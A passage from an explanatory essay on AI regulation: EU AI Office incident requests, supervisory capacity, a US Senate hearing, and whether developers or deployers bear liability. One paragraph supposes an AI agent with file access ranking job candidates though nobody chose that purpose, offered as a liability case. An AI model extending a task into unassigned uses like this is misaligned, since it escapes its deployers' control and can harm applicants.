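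The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the office had found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny. In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been (a figure missing from Anthropic's October report), where the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

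A regulator needs legal power to demand figures from a company and staff who understand the company's systems to check them. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it seems to have the deeper technical team, while the European office can compel companies to answer.

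The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can ask independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This helps, but few such experts exist. For now, much of the system depends on what companies report about themselves. Even the compute figure that triggers the heaviest duties is the provider's own estimate, which the Commission accepts with an error of up to 30%. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify such figures and the companies' test results.

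Dividing supervision between authorities adds another difficulty. If Larch made both the model and the assistant, the AI Office would supervise both. If Rowan made the model, a national authority would normally supervise the assistant and would have to get information about the model through the AI Office. The national authority would need its own specialists to know what to ask for.

American lawmakers rely heavily on witnesses for technical advice. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, two of the three witnesses worked for companies, Sam Altman for OpenAI and Christina Montgomery for IBM. The third was Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor. After Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run it. Altman answered that he loved his current job. One hearing can't show how far companies dominate such advice,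 but in this one a senator readily looked for a regulator among the people the agency would regulate.

In a survey cited by Lynch, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share among the countries covered.

### Who should carry the duties?

The European Parliament debated this question in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI developers to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules, some of which had not yet taken effect.

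A developer can often prevent harm more cheaply than its customers can. If a model regularly gives dangerous answers about medicines, one correction by the developer can protect everyone who uses it. A clinic can't retrain the model and may never learn that other clinics had the same problem. Developers are also more likely to be able to pay damages, while someone injured by a small software company's product may collect nothing if the company has since closed.

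Deployers know how they use a system, and they decide how much to rely on it. A model that occasionally misreads a CV does little harm if it only drafts summaries that someone checks, but a lot if it rejects applicants automatically. A developer that had to answer for every use might forbid the risky ones, including some that save lives. The Swiss universities behind Apertus can't monitor everyone who downloads it, and they would probably stop releasing models if they were liable for everything users did with them.

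Duties based on use work only if someone can tell how a system is being used. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that offers all its staff a general assistant, which some people in the personnel department use to compare candidates. If this makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary companies would have duties they could not fulfil, since they know almost nothing about the model. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the rules by never writing down what its staff use the assistant for.

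AI agents make the boundary even less clear. An agent with access to company files might start ranking job candidates as a step in a larger task, without anyone having chosen that purpose. The Act's rule about changing a system's purpose assumes that a person made the change. The agent's developer could reasonably have foreseen this behaviour, and the employer could have kept the agent away from the personnel files, so there is a good case for giving both of them duties.

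Companies often try to settle these questions by contract, with advice from law firms such as Orrick, which published *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A large bank can negotiate with a lab over documents, access and who pays for mistakes, but a village school will usually have to accept the standard terms. Joint liability at least keeps that imbalance from deciding whether an injured person gets paid, because Anna can recover the full amount from Larch without knowing what it agreed with Rowan.
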